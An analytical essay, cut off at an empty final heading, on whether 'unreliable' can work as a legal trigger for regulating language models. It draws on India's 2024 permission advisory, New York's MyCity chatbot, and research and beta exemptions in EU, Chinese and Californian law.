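# Can unreliability be a coherent legal trigger for regulating language models?

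## What a legal trigger must do, and what "unreliable" can mean

Governments have begun to regulate language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Each of these laws needs a legal trigger, the condition that brings a duty, a ban or a need for permission into force. Several governments have looked to the computing power used to make a model, or to what people use it for. India tried unreliability. On 1 March 2024, as Sinha (2024) reported in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, the country's IT ministry asked platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering any "unreliable" AI model to Indian users. The ministry withdrew the demand two weeks later.

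Suppose a company needs permission to release an unreliable chatbot. Its new chatbot gets most questions right and some wrong, sometimes gives different answers to the same question, and has a home page that warns of mistakes. Neither the company nor an official checking on it can tell from the word "unreliable" whether this chatbot needs permission. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and has no single stated use to judge it against. A navigation app, by contrast, is unreliable at navigation if it sends drivers to the wrong street.

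### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts, and a speed limit shows all of them at work. The table sets one beside the Indian demand.

| Part | A speed limit | "Unreliable models need permission" |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | A vehicle on a given road | A model, a piece of software or an algorithm |
| Property | Speed | Unreliability |
| Test | Radar or a speed camera | None named |
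| Cut-off | 55 miles per hour | None named |
| Who decides | A police officer, then a court | The ministry grants permission; nobody has the task of judging reliability |
| Consequence | A fine | Permission before release |

Lawmakers have choices in each row. They can regulate a model, the larger system around it, the service that the public uses, or the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying rules for the most advanced AI to developers above a certain yearly spending on research or computing, whatever their individual models are like. A ministry, an outside tester, a court or the developer itself can make the decision, though a developer judging its own product has a conflict of interest.

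The consequence may be a ban, a need for permission, a compulsory label or liability for damage, and its severity should match the quality of the test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a crude proxy for risk should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that costly or final ones need a measure closer to the risk itself. By that reasoning, a loose word like "unreliable" might justify requiring a warning, but keeping a product off the market would need a much more precise test.

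### Before release and after harm

A law can act before anyone gets hurt, through permits and safety standards, or afterwards, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which approach works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each approach costs to run.

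For language models, there are arguments for both liability and safety rules set in advance. A developer usually knows more about its model than a ministry does, which favours liability. But a wrong answer about tenancy law may cost thousands of people a little each, and few of them will sue over a loss that they may never trace to a chatbot, which favours rules set in advance. The two approaches can also work together. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that relying on negligence suits alone is inefficient under uncertainty, and that safety rules set in advance can correct the inefficiency.

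The case for keeping liability as one of the legal tools rests on harms that nobody can foresee. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. Liability does not depend on such foresight, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sees an advantage in the ability of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to deal with risks no policymaker has yet described. The timing matters a great deal for a trigger based on unreliability, because a court hearing a claim can examine one answer, one person and one loss, while an official deciding on a release has to judge millions of answers that the model has not yet produced.

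### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not exceed 55 miles per hour", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Working out the right speed limit in advance takes effort, which is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. But a 55-mile limit prohibits a careful driver from going faster on an empty road, while allowing a reckless one to do 50 in fog. A standard can cover the driver in the fog, but nobody knows beforehand exactly what speed it allows.

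"Unreliable" is a standard, which is not a flaw in itself, since courts have long applied the standard of "reasonable care". The problem arises when a standard determines who needs prior permission, because a company must know what the law requires before it acts, and much of a standard's content is settled only later. US law also judges new medicines before sale by a broad standard, safety and effectiveness, but every new medicine needs approval, so no manufacturer has to guess whether its product does. Under the Indian demand, only unreliable models needed permission, so companies had to decide whether a model was unreliable before applying.

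Guesswork of this kind can make a law invalid. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) cites the US Supreme Court's 1926 objection to statutes so vague that people "must necessarily guess at" their meaning, and the European Union's principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to find out what their obligations are. Uncertainty about a category's boundary also leads some companies to do more than the law requires out of caution and others to break it unintentionally, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI.

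### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model builds its reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, rather than looking up a stored reply. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible passages just 20 tokens long (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). No tester can check them all, so any measurement of a model covers only a sample of its possible outputs.

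The same question can get different answers because the software usually picks the next token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens a greater chance. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring token. Suppose the next token will be either "yes", with a score of 2, or "no", with a score of 1. The standard formula divides each score by the temperature, raises e to that power, and takes each result as a share of the total. At a temperature of 1, "yes" comes up 73% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero its share approaches 100%. If the correct answer is "no", lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent but also wrong more often.

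Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers in practice. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation, including small numerical differences that depend on how a provider's computers batch requests, and changes in the web pages or databases that a product consults. Variation matters more when the model can act. In their example, a customer-support agent given the same message in two runs asks the customer a clarifying question in one and recommends passing the case to a human in the other.

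Much of this lies outside the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between "model" and "system". It proposes one for today's neural networks. A model is the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface for input and output, any other parts, and the configuration connecting them. On that definition, a chatbot's instructions, its filters and the documents it searches belong to the system, and the temperature setting seems to as well.

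Courts and regulators have already dealt with the boundary between a model and the product built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of the app had elicited the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model. Similarly, when a ministry calls a "model" unreliable, the problem may lie in someone's instructions or an out-of-date database, and the model's developer may not have been responsible for either.

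### What people mean by "unreliable"

In everyday speech, people may call a chatbot unreliable because it is often wrong, inconsistent, overconfident or insufficiently tested. They may also mean that it is brittle, so that a small change in wording or conditions makes it fail, or that its answers are politically unwelcome. MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in October 2023 to tell business owners about local rules, shows how much these complaints can differ.

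MyCity was often wrong. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reports that the bot's answers allowed businesses to take their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. When one reporter asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, the bot correctly answered yes. According to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, ten staff members then asked the same question and all got "no". The bot was perfectly consistent across those ten trials, even though its only correct answer was the earlier one that differed from them.

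The bot's answers to another question did vary. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the bot answered with a flat no. Reporters asked the identical question twice more, and both replies were drastically different from the lawyer's. The Markup thought the city might have changed the bot in the meantime, in which case random token sampling was not the cause. None of these trials measured brittleness, which would have required asking the same question in several wordings.

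The bot also overstated its own reliability. Its page carried a warning not to treat the responses as professional advice, but when a reporter asked whether the bot was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this kind of failure to training and grading. Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score, and developers tune their models to score well. This produces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact.

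"Insufficiently tested" describes what the developer has done and gives little information about how the product behaves. A chatbot might be excellent before anyone tests it, or still be bad after a long trial. The Indian clause combined the two ideas in the phrase "under-testing / unreliable", quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. New York's chatbot page displayed the words "a beta product" more prominently after the newspaper reports, about five months after launch, but the bot still gave false answers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that when the city shut the bot down in early 2026, the page announced that the "beta test has ended".

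Political support for a chatbot can be unrelated to its reliability. The mayor who launched MyCity defended it while it was giving illegal advice, and the next mayor cut it to save money. A chatbot can also anger a minister with an answer that is true, stable and suitably cautious. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the Indian demand to an answer that Google's Gemini gave a journalist about the prime minister.

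The choice of meaning also changes which models look worst. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions, as long as it declines nearly all those it would get wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out more generally that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one very reliable within its limits. A ministry that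 wanted "unreliable" models off the market would have to specify whether it meant models with low accuracy or models that often give wrong answers instead of declining.

### Five tests of a coherent trigger

Schuett's requirements for a legal definition include precision, ease of use, and a scope that is neither too wide nor too narrow for the law's purpose. Heim and Koessler look for a metric that tracks risk, that regulators can measure before release, and that developers cannot easily circumvent. Combined and adapted to language models, these requirements give five tests.

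1. **The trigger separates some models from others.** A condition that every model meets gives a regulator nothing to sort by.
2. **Assessors agree on it.** Otherwise a model's legal position depends on who happened to examine it.
3. **Someone can know it before release.** A company cannot seek permission on the strength of a fact that emerges only in public use.
4. **It tracks the harm in view.** A measure with no link to the harm burdens safe products and lets dangerous ones through.
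5. **Relabelling cannot evade it.** If adding or deleting the word "beta" changes a product's legal treatment, companies will edit the word and leave the product alone.

The third test applies only to laws that act before a model's release, because a court awarding damages can wait for the facts. The first test is harder to pass than it looks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. If "unreliable" means "sometimes states falsehoods", it therefore covers every model. A workable trigger would have to specify how often a model states falsehoods, and on which questions.

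A numerical trigger has its own problems. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might adjust its score on a particular benchmark, a standard set of test questions, without much changing what the model can do. They also expect a frequent trade-off between how easy a measure is to take and how closely it tracks the risk. This trade-off is steep for reliability. Wrong answers on a fixed exam are easy to count, and two laboratories could probably agree on the count, but the exam may have little to do with the questions that a worried tenant asks. A record of the losses people suffered by trusting a chatbot would track the harm much more closely, but it doesn't exist when the model is released.

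## India's 2024 rule on permission for "unreliable" models

India's demand for permission arose from a dispute over one chatbot answer. In February 2024, an X user posted screenshots of Gemini, Google's chatbot, answering a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to The Tribune's *AI tool 'not reliable'*, Gemini described Modi as "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It suggested a Google search in response to a similar question about Donald Trump.

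Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for information technology, reacted in less than 12 hours. He wrote on X that Gemini had directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the country's IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Indian law protects an "intermediary", a company that stores or passes on other people's material, from liability for that material. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, a company must carry out the "due diligence" that the IT Rules prescribe. Rule 3(1)(b) requires it to make reasonable efforts to stop its users from posting certain content, including patently false or misleading information. The Wire, an Indian news site, found it hard to see how Gemini had broken the rule when its answer was a statement of fact about what Modi's critics had alleged.

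On 24 February, Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and conceded that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on some prompts about current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied, "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law." He added that nobody should experiment on India's citizens with "unreliable platforms/algorithms/ models".

Six days later, his ministry told platforms to get permission for "unreliable" models, software and algorithms. The timing and shared vocabulary suggest that the legal term came from Google's disclaimer, by way of the minister's retort. If so, it did not originate as a measure of how often Gemini was wrong. Google had used the word to excuse an embarrassing answer, and Chandrasekhar objected to that answer because he thought it was unlawful.

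### The clause of 1 March

The demand took up one clause of a two-page letter from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). MeitY presented the letter as a continuation of a December 2023 advisory about companies' existing duties. India was about to hold a general election, and other clauses told platforms not to permit bias, discrimination or threats to the integrity of elections.

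The letter addressed "all intermediaries / platforms". Indian law defines an intermediary but, as Sinha observed, neither the Act nor the Rules define a platform. *Analysis* (Tripathy, 2024), a lawyer's commentary on the advisory, gives the example of an online shop that sells its own stock, which is a platform in the ordinary sense but not an intermediary. Chatbots are harder to classify because they compose their replies and do not simply pass on what somebody else wrote.

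The clause's list included AI models, generative AI and "software(s) or algorithm(s)". If the words "Artificial Intelligence" at the start apply to the whole list, the clause covered only AI products. Otherwise, it also covered other unreliable software, such as a spam filter.

The condition "under-testing / unreliable" has at least two readings. "Under testing" can mean that tests are still going on, and the law firm JSA took it that way when it paraphrased the phrase as "under-trial". Sinha read it as "undertested", meaning that the developer has not tested enough. A chatbot that has spent two years in a careful public trial is still under trial but hardly undertested, while one that its developer checked for a week and then declared finished is undertested but no longer under trial. The slash is also ambiguous, since it could mean "or", or it could mean that the ministry thought both words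 described the same products.

The clause applied to making models available to users on the "Indian Internet", a term that was also undefined, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted. A company with a website for Indian customers was presumably covered. It is less clear who was covered when a foreign developer had posted a model online for anyone to download. The developer may have no Indian business, and each Indian company that installs the model could be the one making it available. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus.AI, read the clause that way and complained that companies would need approval "for merely deploying a 7b open-source model", a fairly small model with seven billion parameters.

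"Explicit permission" had to come from the Government of India, but the ministry named no office to receive applications, set no deadline for a decision and gave no grounds for refusal. Tripathy adds that companies did not know what information to submit. Even a model with permission had to carry a label warning of its output's fallibility or unreliability, so permission was not a finding that the model was reliable. Officials also could not sensibly have refused a model just for being unreliable, since every model that needed permission was unreliable or under testing. They would have needed some other ground for deciding, and the letter gave none. This left a lot of room for political judgement in a dispute that had begun with an answer about the head of government. The Wire reported that lawyers, including Apar Gupta, were asking whether a government with its own political biases should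 decide what can go online.

The "consent popup" was optional, because companies "may" use one to tell users about possible errors. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) points out that a consent popup normally asks users to agree to something, whereas this one only had to inform them. The ministry did not explain what would happen if a user clicked "no".

Intermediaries had to comply "with immediate effect" and send a status report within 15 days. The permission clause covered the "use" of unreliable models as well as their launch. Read literally, it meant that a chatbot Indians were already using needed permission at once, but there was no procedure for getting it.

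The letter's wording is inconsistent about whether compliance was mandatory. The ministry "advised" companies of their duties, told them that they "must" have permission, and "requested" compliance. It warned of prosecution for breaking the Act or the Rules, but neither required companies to get permission for an AI model.

### Startups and the "insurance policy"

Software companies objected strongly. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, whose startup Kisan AI was training a low-cost model to identify crop pests and diseases, called it "terrible and demotivating". Sinha quotes startups' fear that only giant corporations could afford the extra testing and the approval process. A company of five people might build a chatbot on somebody else's model in a few weeks, so waiting indefinitely for a permit could cost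 it more than building the product did.

On 4 March, Chandrasekhar posted on X that the advisory applied to "significant platforms" and not to startups. The ministry did not amend the text, and Tripathy notes that a minister's posts have no statutory effect. The posts also left unclear which platforms were significant. The IT Rules define a "significant social media intermediary", a category that starts at 5 million registered users in India, and Sinha assumed that the minister meant this. But a social media intermediary primarily or solely enables its users to interact with one another, while a chatbot mostly lets one person interact with a model. On that reading, the clarification might have exempted the kind of product that started the dispute.

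Exempting startups also changed the trigger. If a startup and a large platform offer the same model with the same settings, the model makes the same mistakes on both, yet only the large platform would need permission. A reasonable argument for this is that a large platform's mistakes reach more people, and registered users are also easy to count. But that argument is about reach, so it would apply equally to a large platform with a very reliable model.

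Chandrasekhar also defended the rule by writing that seeking permission and warning users was an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, asked how the government could insure one private party against a claim by another. Sinha could not identify any legal provision that allowed the government to offer such protection, and asked why startups should go without it if it was real. A permit could have given a company some protection only if a statute required courts to treat it as a defence, and no such statute was proposed.

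### Permission goes and the label stays

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. Deccan Herald (2024) quoted the new labelling clause, and JSA compared the two versions point by point.

| | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required | Dropped |
| Products covered | "Under-testing / unreliable" models, software or algorithms | "Under-tested/unreliable" models, software or algorithms, "or further development on such models" |
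| Definition or test | None | None |
| Label | "Possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" | "Possible inherent fallibility or unreliability" |
| Popup | Optional | Optional, with equivalents allowed |
| Status report | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Unlawful content that platforms must keep out | Content unlawful under the IT Act and Rules | Content unlawful under any law in force |

The change from "under-testing" to "under-tested" favours Sinha's reading, in which the fault is too little testing. The ministry did not say how much testing would be enough. The new words about "further development" extended the category to products that companies build on an unreliable model. A company could therefore have to label its product because of a weakness in the original model, even if it had fixed that weakness.

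It also remained unclear who had to comply. Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight insights from MeitY's latest advisory* reports that the ministry sent the new version to eight of the largest services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not on the list. JSA still read the text as covering all intermediaries and platforms, and Tripathy advised all intermediaries to heed it.

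A label is a milder requirement than a permit, so it suits a vague trigger better. Tripathy expected a minimal disclaimer to satisfy the labelling clause and few companies to have difficulty complying.

Companies can comply easily, however, because the label is uninformative. Every language model can state falsehoods, so "possible inherent fallibility" describes all of them. Suppose one chatbot gets 1 answer in 100 wrong and another gets 40 wrong. The label is true of both, so it doesn't help a user decide which to trust. The ministry set no standard for deciding which models need the label, so a cautious company will put it on all its models.

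Google's statement that Gemini "may not always be reliable" would probably have satisfied the new clause if the company had shown it to users beforehand. The minister had rejected that statement as an excuse in February, and three weeks later his ministry asked companies to publish a very similar one. The two positions are compatible, since a company can owe its users a warning and still be responsible for unlawful output, but the label added little to what Google had already volunteered. A label naming the subjects on which the chatbot tends to fail would have been more useful. Google had named two, current events and politics, but the ministry did not ask companies for that kind of detail.

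### The case for testing before release

In his best argument, Chandrasekhar said that India was moving to a regime in which a product needs "a lot of rigour" before launch, and that nobody sells cars or microprocessors the way companies release AI. He asked why nothing protected the public from AI products straight out of the laboratory.

The complaint is persuasive. Shortly before a national election, Google had admitted that a product already open to the public was weak on political questions. A disclaimer leaves users to check the answers, though they know less about the product than its developer and often cannot verify them. Waiting for lawsuits would not help much either, because voters who believe false political information seldom have a measurable loss to sue over.

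But the comparison with cars supports a different scheme from the one the ministry wrote. Governments approve car designs against published technical requirements, and car manufacturers, like makers of new medicines, do not decide whether their products need approval. Microprocessors are a weaker example, because manufacturers test them largely for themselves and their customers and do not need a government permit for each design. Tripathy found that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratories for establishing that an AI tool had been adequately tested. She noted that even the most widely used tools had error margins and kept changing.

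Tripathy contrasted the advisory with the US executive order of October 2023, which required certain AI developers to disclose safety test results to the government but did not create a licensing regime. A similar disclosure duty would have addressed part of Chandrasekhar's complaint. Officials would have learned the results of lab testing before the product reached the public, without anyone first having to decide whether it was "unreliable".

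### Vagueness and legal authority in India

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act for being too vague. The section made it a crime to send computer messages that were "grossly offensive" or "menacing", or that the sender knew to be false and meant to cause annoyance or inconvenience. The Act did not define these terms. The court held that people could not tell which messages were criminal and that the authorities had no clear standard for enforcing the section. It also found that the section restricted far more speech than the constitution allows.

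Part of the court's reasoning applies closely to "unreliable". The judges looked at English prosecutions under similar wording, in which courts at different levels had reached opposite conclusions about the same message. They reasoned that if trained judges could not agree on what was grossly offensive or menacing, the words gave nobody a manageable standard. Two officials could disagree just as completely about whether a chatbot is unreliable if one tested it on arithmetic and the other on politicians, and the advisory gave no reason to prefer either test.

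The precedent does not settle how a court would have ruled on the advisory. Section 66A created a criminal offence aimed directly at speech, while the clause of 1 March required a permit for a product. A court would also have had to decide first whether the advisory was law at all. Sinha argued that advisories have no statutory force and only explain existing law. Tripathy thought the permission requirement was arguably an overreach, because nothing in the Act empowered the ministry to create a licensing system. The advisory's weak legal basis would have helped a company that ignored it, but might also have made the advisory harder to challenge, since the ministry could have defended it as a suggestion that nobody had to follow.

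A later case is a closer parallel. In 2023, the government amended the IT Rules to require intermediaries to act when a government fact-checking unit found news about the government to be fake, false or misleading. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in 2024, partly because it did not define those words. An appeal is pending before the Supreme Court, according to *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026*, a submission by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. "Fake, false or misleading" is arguably more precise than "unreliable", because it describes a particular statement that a court can compare with the facts.

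### Indian policy since 2024

The government has since moved away from permits for models. In November 2025, a committee appointed by MeitY published the voluntary *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being, and recommended that sector regulators govern applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, where developers could test new systems under constraints and with some legal immunity if they published what they tested and the risks they observed. The 2024 advisory had provided no such setting for products that really were under testing.

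India's securities regulator already follows the sectoral approach. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), regulations from February 2025 make stock exchanges and other supervised firms responsible for all the consequences of AI outputs they rely on, whether they built the tool or bought it. The regulator therefore does not have to sort AI tools into reliable and unreliable ones.

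The binding rules India did adopt have a different trigger. Since 20 February 2026, intermediaries have had to label "synthetically generated information" and attach traceable metadata to it. This means artificial audio, images and video that look authentic and that viewers are likely to mistake for a real person or event. ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026) describes an exemption for good-faith editing such as colour correction. The same amendment cut the time for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to 3, which Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) criticises.

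An inspector can apply this definition to a particular video without knowing how often the model behind it makes mistakes, though people may disagree about whether a clip looks authentic. The definition leaves out text, so a chatbot could give thousands of written answers that misstate the law, or repeat the answer about Modi, without producing synthetically generated information as defined. The 15 March advisory therefore still covers cases that the 2026 rules do not, and AZB & Partners still listed it among the ministry's advisories on 1 July 2026.

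That advisory could matter more if the government completes another amendment. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), published on 30 March 2026, contains a draft Rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories, clarifications and guidelines. Compliance would become part of the due diligence that safe harbour depends on. Until then, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined statutory consequence.

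The amendment has moved more slowly than the ministry predicted. The ministry revised the draft in April and received between 4,000 and 7,000 submissions by email. On 22 May, an official told ThePrint that the final rules should be ready by the end of the month, but they were still a draft on 1 July. On 22 August, an official said the ministry might bring the rule on advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

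Draft Rule 3(4) would probably not make the 2024 advisory binding as it stands, so the ministry would have to write a new version. SFLC.in expects the rule to cover similar advisories issued after the rule takes effect. The draft also requires each advisory to state its legal basis and which intermediaries it applies to. According to Tripathy, the 15 March text cites no specific provision as its legal basis, and the text still uses the undefined word "platforms".

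A new version could repeat the word "unreliable", because none of the draft's conditions requires the ministry to define the property it regulates or to name a test for it. A permit requirement would be harder to revive than a label, because advisories must relate to duties already in the relevant part of the IT Rules and be consistent with the Act. Outsiders might have trouble checking whether the ministry had respected those limits. CyberPeace's *Regulating Speech or Controlling It* notes that the draft does not require the ministry to publish its advisories. In 2024, the public learned of the permission demand from journalists who had obtained copies.

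It is also unclear how much pressure the draft rule would put on chatbots. Losing safe harbour would be very serious for YouTube, which carries other people's videos. A company that offers only a chatbot may have no safe harbour to lose, because the protection covers third-party material, and the committee behind the 2025 guidelines thought it would not apply to many systems that generate or modify content. The government declined to settle the point in July 2026. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that whether a chatbot service counts as an intermediary depends on its nature and functions.

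The ministry still regulates through advisories. Its latest calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users whose posts they concern, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December.

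## "Beta", "experimental" and "research" as legal categories

India's clause covered products that were "under-testing" as well as unreliable ones. Testing is a stage of development, and lawmakers can use a product's stage as a legal trigger without measuring how well it performs. An official has to find out whether a company is still testing its chatbot or already offering it to the public, which is usually easier than finding out how often the chatbot is wrong.

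Lawmakers have treated unfinished products in two opposite ways. A research exemption relaxes duties during development, when the product can harm few people outside the laboratory and paperwork could slow useful work. A testing permit adds duties, because an unfinished product may be more dangerous than a finished one. Companies therefore gain by calling a chatbot experimental under an exemption, whereas India's permission rule gave them a reason to call it finished.

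### Labels on public AI products

AI companies release products to the public under labels such as "beta", "experimental", "preview" and "research". OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025 and offered it first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025, opened it to free users within days, later called it a "preview", and declared it generally available in June. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, which lets its Claude model work with files on a user's computer, as a research preview for paying customers.

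"Beta", "experimental" and "research" have no fixed meaning across the industry. A company may use them to warn of bugs, or to notify software developers that it could change or withdraw the model at short notice. The labels don't show how many people use a model or how much testing remains. New York's MyCity chatbot, for example, stayed in "beta" for more than two years.

### The EU's exclusions for research and testing

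The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two exclusions that could apply to a product under development. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a product is placed on the market or put into service. The reasons, according to Recital 25, are that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

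The research exclusion is narrow because research must be the only purpose. A university that builds a language model to study grammar can rely on it. A company that learns from its customers' conversations also has a commercial purpose, so it must rely instead on the exclusion in Article 2(8), which ends when the model is released.

A public beta will usually count as a release. Under the Act, a company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The definition does not require the product to be finished, so a company that opens a free beta chatbot to anyone in France has placed it on the market. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exclusion for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the company cannot rely on that exclusion by arguing that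 the public is helping it to test. A trial with 30 hired testers is a harder case, because the company may not have supplied anything to the market.

The exclusion may end before the public sees the product. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. On that reading, a developer whose engineers use an unreleased model in their daily work may already have put it into service.

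The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 also gives the word "beta" some legal effect. The Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and its main duties apply from December 2027. It lets companies release unfinished software, such as beta versions, before it complies, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice. The Act sets no fixed period, so an inspector would still have to judge how long testing needs to take.

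### Supervised trials in the EU

A company that wants to test a system on real people before its release can apply to join a regulatory sandbox. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the company and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system for a limited time, with safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running. It also lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model. Most of the best-known chatbots fit that description, but smaller companies get priority.

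Article 60 allows real-world testing outside a sandbox, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* lists the fields Article 60 covered before the Omnibus, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in many products that already have their own EU safety laws, and a new Article 60a lets member states set up similar schemes for products such as cars and aircraft. The Omnibus did not change the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

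The provider proposes an Article 60 test, and a national authority has to approve the plan. In countries that allow it, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more if the provider explains why it needs the time. The system's decisions must be ones that can be reversed or disregarded. An employer could test a recruitment tool this way, but the procedure isn't open to a general chatbot with no high-risk use. The chatbot's provider has to keep its testing out of public view, join a sandbox, or accept whichever of the Act's ordinary duties apply.

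### Public access in China and California

China's exemption depends on whether the public can use the product. Article 2 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A chatbot open to everyone falls outside the exemption even if its maker calls it experimental. The research needs no approval. The exemption has no time limit, but one is hardly necessary because the exemption ends as soon as the developer opens the service to the public.

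A technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, makes a similar distinction for companies that build on third-party models. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that a company may not offer a public service based on such a model if it is unregistered, but may use it for research and development.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on models trained with very large amounts of computing power, defines deployment by access and purpose. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model.

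An outside laboratory that tests a model for weaknesses clearly fits the exception. A public preview fits it poorly, because most users just want an essay or some code, even if the developer learns from their use. But the statute does not specify whose purpose matters or limit the number of evaluators, so a developer could argue that it ran a free preview mainly to evaluate the model. If the argument succeeded, a smaller developer would avoid only a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million would gain more, because its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

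Even before deployment, those large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. They therefore cannot avoid SB 53 entirely by keeping a model "in research".

### California's permits for driverless cars

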